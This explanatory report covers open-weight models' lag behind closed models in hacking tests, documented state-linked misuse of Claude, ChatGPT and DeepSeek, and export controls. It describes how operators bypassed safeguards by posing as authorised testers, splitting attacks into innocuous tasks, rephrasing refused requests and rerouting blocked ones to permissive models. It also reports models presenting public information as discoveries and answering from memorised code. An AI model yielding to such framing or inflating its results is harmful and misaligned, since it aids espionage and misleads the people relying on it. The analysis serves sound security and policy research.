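That model is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which came out in August. CAISI estimated in September that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a combined hacking score from the research group Epoch AI and found a larger gap of six to seven months.

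### From test scores to months

A capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, testers give both kinds of model the same tasks. They find the earliest closed model that scored about as well as the open-weight model, then compare the two release dates.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test scores each attempt on a 16-point scale. The lowest points are for reaching the flaw and crashing the program, and the highest is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

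In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57% on this test, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at around 40%. GLM-5.3 has scored between 52% and 61%, depending on who ran it and how many tries they allowed. Its closest match is therefore Mythos Preview:

August 2026 (GLM-5.3) − April 2026 (Mythos Preview) ≈ 4 months.

Barry's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, leads to January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The difference between that and a four-month lag matters more than two or three months usually would, because AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.3 has made much of that jump if the lag is four months, but is level with the models that came before it if the lag is six or seven.

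### What GLM-5.3 can do

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October. The model averaged 8.34 points out of 16, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). It reached the most serious class of exploit on eight of the 41 flaws, including arbitrary code execution on seven. Opus 4.8 reached that class once and GLM-5.2 never did. The test software ran each exploit to check what it did and gave no points for a description alone.

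Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month.

ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in a real browser. Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM-5.3 on complete browsers in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). They had it exploit the patch gap, the period between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox are public before they ship, so an attacker can work out which flaw they repair and attack people who still have the old version.

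GLM-5.3 did this for all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing.

This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the target was current software with its protections on. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, and about the same amount on Chrome without success. Their attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed an additional, unpublished flaw, which they reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

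The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks using 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, where each stage depends on the one before. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of up to eight months on this kind of work. AsiaOne adds that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

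Anthropic found a much smaller gap. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, AsiaOne reports. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also describes simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and would like governments to worry about such releases, but it also has little to gain from saying that a free product is nearly as good as its own.

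GLM-5.3 may already have lost the open-weight lead. Ament and colleagues mention early benchmark data suggesting that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could be stronger at this kind of work, even though Moonshot removed hacking data from its training. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot could meet that aim and still reduce the lag to zero, because a model that only matched the best closed one would not extend the absolute frontier.

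Open-weight models may now be only slightly behind closed models in ordinary programming. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These are the developer's own figures, and Chinese models have sometimes scored lower in the government tests than in their developers' tests.

### The government tests of summer 2026

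AISI's July study is the best public evidence on how the lag has changed, because it used the same 70 short tasks to compare older and newer models. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, reverse-engineering programs, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

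GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI tested longer attacks on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

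AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This understates the lag of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on long attacks, which must have been more than seven months. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even when it was new.

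An earlier test also suggests that open-weight models used to be further behind in hacking. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored below Claude Opus 4, an older model. On one set of school-level mathematics problems, it beat Claude Opus 4 and narrowly beat GPT-5.

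Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was clearly better at hacking, but the closed models had advanced much further. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

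GLM-5.3 achieved code execution in seven cases, weeks after K3 had achieved it in none, so an open-weight model can gain a particular skill quickly, though seven is still well short of 20.

The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, so their scores reflect what they could do for a fully trusted user. Ordinary customers get much less help, as OpenAI's exploit tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. Someone with only an ordinary account and no jailbreak may already get more help with an exploit from a downloaded model than from the best closed one.

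CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 matched AISI's estimate of a four-month lag in hacking. It rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added a public jailbreak. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given, which ask for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. A spy could therefore get the model's help by leaving out the motive, without modifying the weights.

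### Why the estimates disagree

Some testers measured only hacking, while others also measured general ability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind across hacking, programming, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026.

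| Open-weight model | Tester | What was tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases from January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, in The Decoder | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
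| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, in AsiaOne | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. A difference of two or three months between estimates may be due almost entirely to the choice of tasks.

The way testers set up a model can matter far more than that. When Japan's institute first ran Z.AI's GLM-5.3, it averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool, so any exploit it wrote there scored nothing. The institute then changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model, and the average rose to 8.34.

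Mistakes like this make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates them slightly, because it did not search for the best settings for each model. CAISI also did not remove the refusals trained into GLM-5.2. A government with a team of specialists can search for better settings for months and fine-tune the model on its own examples.

Token limits can hide ability too. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, counted in hours of expert work. On this measure GLM-5, an earlier Z.AI model, was 5.7 months behind. When the testers gave GPT-5.3 Codex another try at its failed tasks with 10 million tokens, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Since time horizons have recently doubled every 5.7 months, the extra tokens were worth

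log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months

of progress, well over the whole lag. Someone who gives an open-weight model a large budget may therefore get further than someone who uses a newer closed model sparingly. If both spend more, the lag may hardly change. AISI found the same closed models to be the nearest match when it raised its limit to 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks.

Other errors make open-weight models look stronger than they are. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or the answers can end up in the model's training data. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be wider only because PortBench is harder, but Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found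 it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on the private test.

Irregular found a related problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had used its memory of the original code. Closed models do this too, so it probably distorts the absolute scores more than it distorts the measured lag.

A White House memorandum of April 2026 made a broader version of this argument, saying that models distilled from American ones only appear to match them, on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied a day later, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as an example. The Firefox attacks support him, whatever GLM-5.3 learned from, because the Firefox versions came out after the model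 and it cannot have memorised how to break them.

Cyber ranges are easier to attack than real networks. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for triggering an alarm, and a path that its designers planted for the attacker to find. These conditions inflate every model's score, and nobody knows whether they favour open or closed models. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, partly because it has few ranges and partly because it can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

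Old tests also stop showing a gap once every good model does well on them. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, a difference too small to show which is better at mathematics. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to compare all historical models on one fixed set of benchmarks.

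Finally, testers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. In July AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated much of that jump in exploit writing within four months. By then OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for hacking. None of these hacking tests shows an open-weight model matching Astra, so the lag behind Astra in hacking is still growing.

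### What the open models cost to run

Open-weight models are cheaper to use, sometimes by a very large factor. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared the cost of short tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
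|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may differ. The saving also depends on how much a model writes. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 used an average of 11.3 million tokens to earn its first points on a task, more than the other two models, but the estimated cost was still only $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8. All 41 tasks together cost about $679.

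An intelligence service could pay any of these sums without noticing. Low prices help it mainly by making repetition cheap, since one Opus run on the range costs as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro. Kimi K3's single completion in ten runs looks different in this light. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten runs have a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of producing at least one. On a range, the failed runs cost only tokens. In a defended network, any of them could alert the staff and lose the attacker the way in, so repetition is worth most in work that an attacker can do privately, such as developing an exploit on a copy of the target's software.

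GLM-5.3 also needs much less hardware than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a format that uses one byte per weight, and in the same format GLM-5.3's weights would take up 320 gigabytes, less than a quarter of K3's 1,400. They would fit in half the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Contractors and proxies who could not justify a machine for K3 might be able to run GLM-5.3, which is also better at hacking.

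### Biology

AISI warns that its results support no conclusions about fields other than hacking. Biology is harder to measure, because a tester can run an exploit to see whether it works but can't safely make a pathogen to check a model's instructions.

The gap is small on general scientific knowledge. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the three closed models tested scored between 91% and 95.5%. On FrontierScience, a set of harder problems from science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the closed models scored 79% to 83%. The questions in both tests have short, checkable answers, so the scores don't show whether a model could help someone whose experiment keeps failing, which is probably closer to what a weapon-maker would need.

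CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded how fully the model complied and did not check whether its answers were correct, so the results measure GLM-5.2's safeguards better than its skill.

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss tested the model's skill, and the version trained for biology came close to the closed model o3. This took specialist data and staff to train the model, both of which a state weapons programme could supply. The programme's biologists could also catch the model's mistakes, which an amateur would be more likely to follow.

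## Which models have state-linked groups been seen using?

In published cases, state-linked groups have mostly used Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the open-weight models of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do better in hacking tests than DeepSeek's models but appear less often in investigations. Some groups have used both closed and open-weight models in the same operation.

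A state-linked group is one that investigators tie to a government, on evidence that varies widely in strength. They may know which ministry a user works for, or only that the user writes in Chinese and collects the kind of information a Chinese spy agency would want. Companies often keep their best evidence private, so readers have to judge a claim by how firmly the company words it.

### Claude as a hacking team

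In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed the group broke into a handful of its targets.

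The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude carry out programming tasks on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, which included mapping networks, finding weak points and sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a system to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

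The operators got this help by telling Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The volume of their activity, which peaked at several requests a second, eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and alerted victims and authorities.

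Claude mainly saved the group labour. Most of the hacking tools were standard ones that anyone can download, and the group's own software mostly connected them to Claude. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

The 2025 report states the link to the Chinese government as fact but gives no evidence for it. In September 2026 Anthropic was slightly more cautious and called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

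The September report also describes a Russian operation that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports that link the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. The hackers stole mail from drone-part manufacturers and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

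AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the Russian group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to detect malware, because the attackers have to pay programmers to replace it. Claude made replacing it fast and cheap, which is more worrying than help with any single break-in.

A group from Changsha, in southern China, that targeted about fifty organisations is harder to attribute. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and one part of it automatically gathered foreign military documents that would interest the Chinese state. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Their hands-on hacking also targeted only victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. They may have been contractors, or ambitious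 students building a portfolio. Claude helped them find more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month.

### Propaganda and surveillance

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. Both groups got around OpenAI's country bans with VPNs, services that hide a user's location.

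A Russian influence operation ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the center hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread so widely that officials denied them.

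ChatGPT played a fairly small part in this operation. The local staff seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used the chatbot to write reports for their superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that OpenAI rated the operation's impact as Category 5, a level that no operation it had previously disrupted had reached. Much of that success therefore came from the local staff, who thought they had ordinary research jobs.

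OpenAI said the evidence suggested a link to Politology, though it did not name a culprit. Politology is reportedly a successor to the propaganda network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. A few weeks before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic had linked Politology to a Claude user in the Central African Republic who produced daily pro-Russian material for a radio station in Bangui. Anthropic cites an assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023. If both companies are right, one Russian organisation used ChatGPT on one continent and Claude on another, and each company saw only the activity on its own service.

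The Iranian operators used seven false names to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments. Few people reacted to the comments, but one of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI traced the accounts to Iran but did not identify who ran them.

Three Iranian propaganda operations used Claude, and Anthropic matched them to three state institutions, one of which belongs to the culture ministry. It could identify the institutions because the users repeatedly told the model where they worked and some of their documents had official footers.

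OpenAI has published other cases during 2026. In August it banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to write social media posts, code for managing their accounts and reports on their own work. Internal reports like these appear in case after case. They show that covert operators spend a good deal of time on paperwork, and they give the AI company a view of the operation that a social network would never get.

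Models sometimes refuse to help state-linked groups. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user did have it edit status reports on a much larger covert effort. An operator can also take a refused request to another model, and the OpenAI report behind the story, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model.

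Police and security services have also used Claude to monitor people. A local Chinese state security bureau used it to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and wrote a manual so that other staff could do the same. In a related case, Claude refused to write a report for suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic also banned 16 accounts that it ties with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. The account holders had used Claude to build tools for identifying and profiling Iranians online.

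Claude's contribution is clearest in an operation against Uyghurs in Syria. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect to possible informants and translated their replies as they arrived. An intelligence service would otherwise have needed a trusted Arabic speaker. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

Most of this work is translating, summarising and drafting, which good open-weight models also do well, so a ban may interrupt it only temporarily.

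### DeepSeek and Chinese hackers

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and malware development. The firm could not always tell which model a group had used, but it said DeepSeek's open-weight models were popular because they perform well and hackers can customise them.

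BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026) gives examples from TeamT5. A group called Grimfengxi reportedly used DeepSeek to write exploit code. Another, Huapi, used a Chinese model while attacking Taiwanese companies' email systems. TeamT5 believes the model was DeepSeek but could not confirm it. A third group, Teleboyi, used AI for the useful but not very advanced task of collecting about 1,000 internet addresses.

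TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Western models were in high demand among these hackers but that their restrictions took much more effort to get around. Kimi K3 was more capable than DeepSeek but too expensive for them to run, and by August TeamT5 had recorded no cases involving it. This is consistent with AISI's tests, in which DeepSeek V4-Pro cost very little to run. A working hacking group may care less about using the strongest available model than about using one it can afford to run all day.

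The doubling of attacks after the groups adopted AI is limited evidence that AI caused the increase, because the groups could also have hired more people or received new orders. A fair test would compare them with similar groups that had not adopted AI, but the published accounts mention no such comparison. TeamT5 can also count only the attacks it detects, and automated attacks may be easier to detect.

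*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which logged 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of about 10%. These numbers don't contradict TeamT5's finding, because they cover an earlier period and include crude attempts that TeamT5 might ignore. Lee also describes a Chinese contractor that scanned networks on an industrial scale for clients including the Ministry of State Security and the army. It started in 2018, long before AI agents could do such work for hackers.

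In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model act on its own. According to BigGo, the attacker targeted more than 460 systems. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attacker as a Chinese-speaking individual in Zhuhai and mentions no link to the government. Some of the targets were in China.

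The agent was better at research than at breaking in. When its first attempt failed, it searched for other serious flaws and ranked them without being told to. It reportedly tried three attacks on its own, and all failed because of how the targets were set up. The attacker stole some data by hand but never took full control of any intended target. Unit 42 still thinks the case matters because the attacker was steadily improving the system. He had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models and briefly tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, apparently to find out which suited him best.

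In June 2026, the security firm Hunt.io found a campaign that combined a closed company's tool with an open-weight model. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Hunt.io's researchers found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing the attackers' logs and source code stolen from victims. The attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro to adapt exploits, look for ways around defences and produce phishing pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked Taiwanese companies and financial firms on three continents. The activity is "consistent with" hackers based in China, which doesn't establish that the Chinese government employed them.

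Other Chinese hackers have used Western models. TeamT5 linked a group called Slime22 to a breach of a Taiwanese technology company. The attackers used Claude Code to help them move through the network, and told Claude that they were security engineers, much as GTG-1002 did. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a seller of hacking tools had used ChatGPT to help decrypt messages stolen from a Western think tank.

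Sometimes investigators can't identify the model. In July 2026 an attacker ran up to eight AI agents against the Taiwanese government for four days, according to the Israeli security firm Dream. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attacker got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test, but that doesn't help identify the model, because both closed and open-weight models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was behind it.

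None of the reports of DeepSeek use states whether the hackers ran the model themselves or sent requests to DeepSeek's own API. This gap is serious because only self-hosting would show that publishing the weights made a difference. If the hackers used the API, DeepSeek could have read their requests and closed their accounts, but it didn't stop them. TeamT5's remark about customisation suggests self-hosting, since retraining a model requires its weights, but hackers can also customise a model by giving it new tools and instructions. Chinese state hackers could probably have used DeepSeek even if it had kept the weights private.

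### Military and security work on private machines

The best evidence of state-linked self-hosting comes from users Anthropic caught on its own service. One was a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. The researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Account data and flagged content linked the researcher to Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

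The researcher also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic does not name this model, but it was probably open-weight, since few institutes can train a good model. The researcher likely used both because Claude was better at programming, while the internal model could be used with information that the researcher would not send to an American company. Banning the account cut off its access to Claude, but the researcher still had the software and the internal model.

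The same division of labour appears in Mali. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform could produce a file on any phone number without requiring a court order. It runs local models on the agency's premises, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban did not affect the system already in use.

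A team in Russia used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The design gave each drone a small language model that would decide whether to attack, observe or return. A model carried on a drone has to work without a connection to its maker, so a closed model available only through an API would be a poor choice. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic believes they were freelancers rather than a state body. They claimed to have funding from the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this.

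Other weapons cases involved only Claude:

- A cell in northern Yemen had it write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and was back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not say which organisation the cell belonged to.
- A user in China had it draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a defence manufacturer that hoped to sell to the Chinese navy, but it could not identify the company.
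- A user linked to Iran had it compile handbooks for targeting US ships in the region from public information.

In these cases, Claude mostly did work that programmers and clerks would otherwise have done. The teams already had the hardware and knew their fields. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni cell fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic also found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not sell it. Many were virologists, and the users had ties to both civilian and military institutions. After Claude blocked some of their requests, the developer added a feature that sent such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator had access again within days. Anthropic does not say whether the competitor's model was open-weight, but the case shows how easily software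 can use a weaker, more permissive model for requests that a stronger one refuses.

These cases are better supported than the older allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models, because Anthropic could read what the users were doing. But Anthropic could do this only because those users also used Claude.

| Case | Models | Link to a state | How the users reached the model |
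|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Anthropic: Chinese state-sponsored, later "suspected" | Anthropic's service |
| Attacks on Ukraine and drone makers | Claude | Anthropic: consistent with a known Russian espionage group | Anthropic's service |
| False think tank in Latin America | ChatGPT | OpenAI: based in Russia, possible link to Politology | OpenAI's service, through VPNs |
| Invented journalists | ChatGPT | OpenAI: based in Iran, nobody named | OpenAI's service, through VPNs |
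| Grimfengxi and Huapi | DeepSeek, unconfirmed for Huapi | TeamT5: Chinese state-affiliated | Not reported |
| Campaign aimed at 460 systems | DeepSeek | None reported | Not reported |
| 13 servers in Hong Kong | Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hunt.io: consistent with hackers based in China | Not reported |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Unknown | Taiwan's digital ministry named nobody | Unknown |
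| Software for suppressing air defences | Claude and an unnamed model | Anthropic: linked to Chinese military research | Anthropic's service and self-hosting |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Claude and unnamed local models | Anthropic: consultant probably working with state intelligence | Anthropic's service and self-hosting |

### Why closed models dominate the published cases

Most of the detailed cases involve closed models, but this is weak evidence of which models governments prefer. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, and it could summarise what each had been doing. Nobody can compile such a list for people who run a model on their own machines.

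A simple example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 state-linked groups use closed models and another 100 host their own. If providers catch and report 20% of the first group, and investigators find 2% of the second, the public will hear of

100 × 0.20 = 20 cases with closed models and

100 × 0.02 = 2 cases with self-hosted ones.

Closed models would look ten times as popular even though the groups used both equally. These percentages are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, but the second is almost certainly much lower than the first.

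Misuse of Chinese labs' own services is also largely missing from public reports. Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that the companies behind Chinese models do not report crimes that involve their products. If a group used DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek would have a record of it but would not publish it.

Outsiders usually learn that a group is using a self-hosted model because someone was careless. The attackers Hunt.io identified left their logs on servers that researchers could find, and the man in Zhuhai had a GitHub account under a known alias. A disciplined intelligence service would make fewer of these mistakes, so the known cases probably overrepresent amateurs and contractors. The closed providers' cases have a similar but weaker bias. Some of the Iranian propagandists, for example, told Claude who employed them.

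Victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. They may see that an attack moved too fast for a person, but the model's name does not have to appear anywhere in their network.

The companies that publish these cases also have a commercial interest in them. TeamT5, Palo Alto Networks and Dream sell protection against hackers, and frightening reports bring in customers. Anthropic and OpenAI can use their reports to promote monitoring that the makers of open-weight models cannot offer. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they don't represent ordinary misuse. The most believable findings are those that make the threat look smaller, such as Unit 42's admission that the attacker it studied never fully took over an intended target and TeamT5's statement that it had seen no use of Kimi K3.

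Even that last finding may already be out of date. When TeamT5 spoke, K3's weights had been public for only about a month and GLM-5.3 had just come out. Anthropic took about two months to publish its findings on GTG-1002, a campaign it could watch on its own servers. Investigators who must wait for a hacker to leave a server exposed may need much longer to learn who is using the models released this autumn.

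## What can governments do about weights published abroad?

By the time investigators learn that a hostile group is running GLM-5.3, the group has its own copy and no government can take it back. Governments can still affect how soon the next such model appears, how capable it is and how easily people can run it. The United States does this mainly through its control of chips. China could order its labs not to publish model weights.

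Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The published file is a poor chokepoint for both legal and practical reasons.

### Why export law barely reaches a published file

American export rules don't cover technology that is already public. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, technology or software is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion is much older than today's AI models and is why a professor can put a paper online without asking the Commerce Department first.

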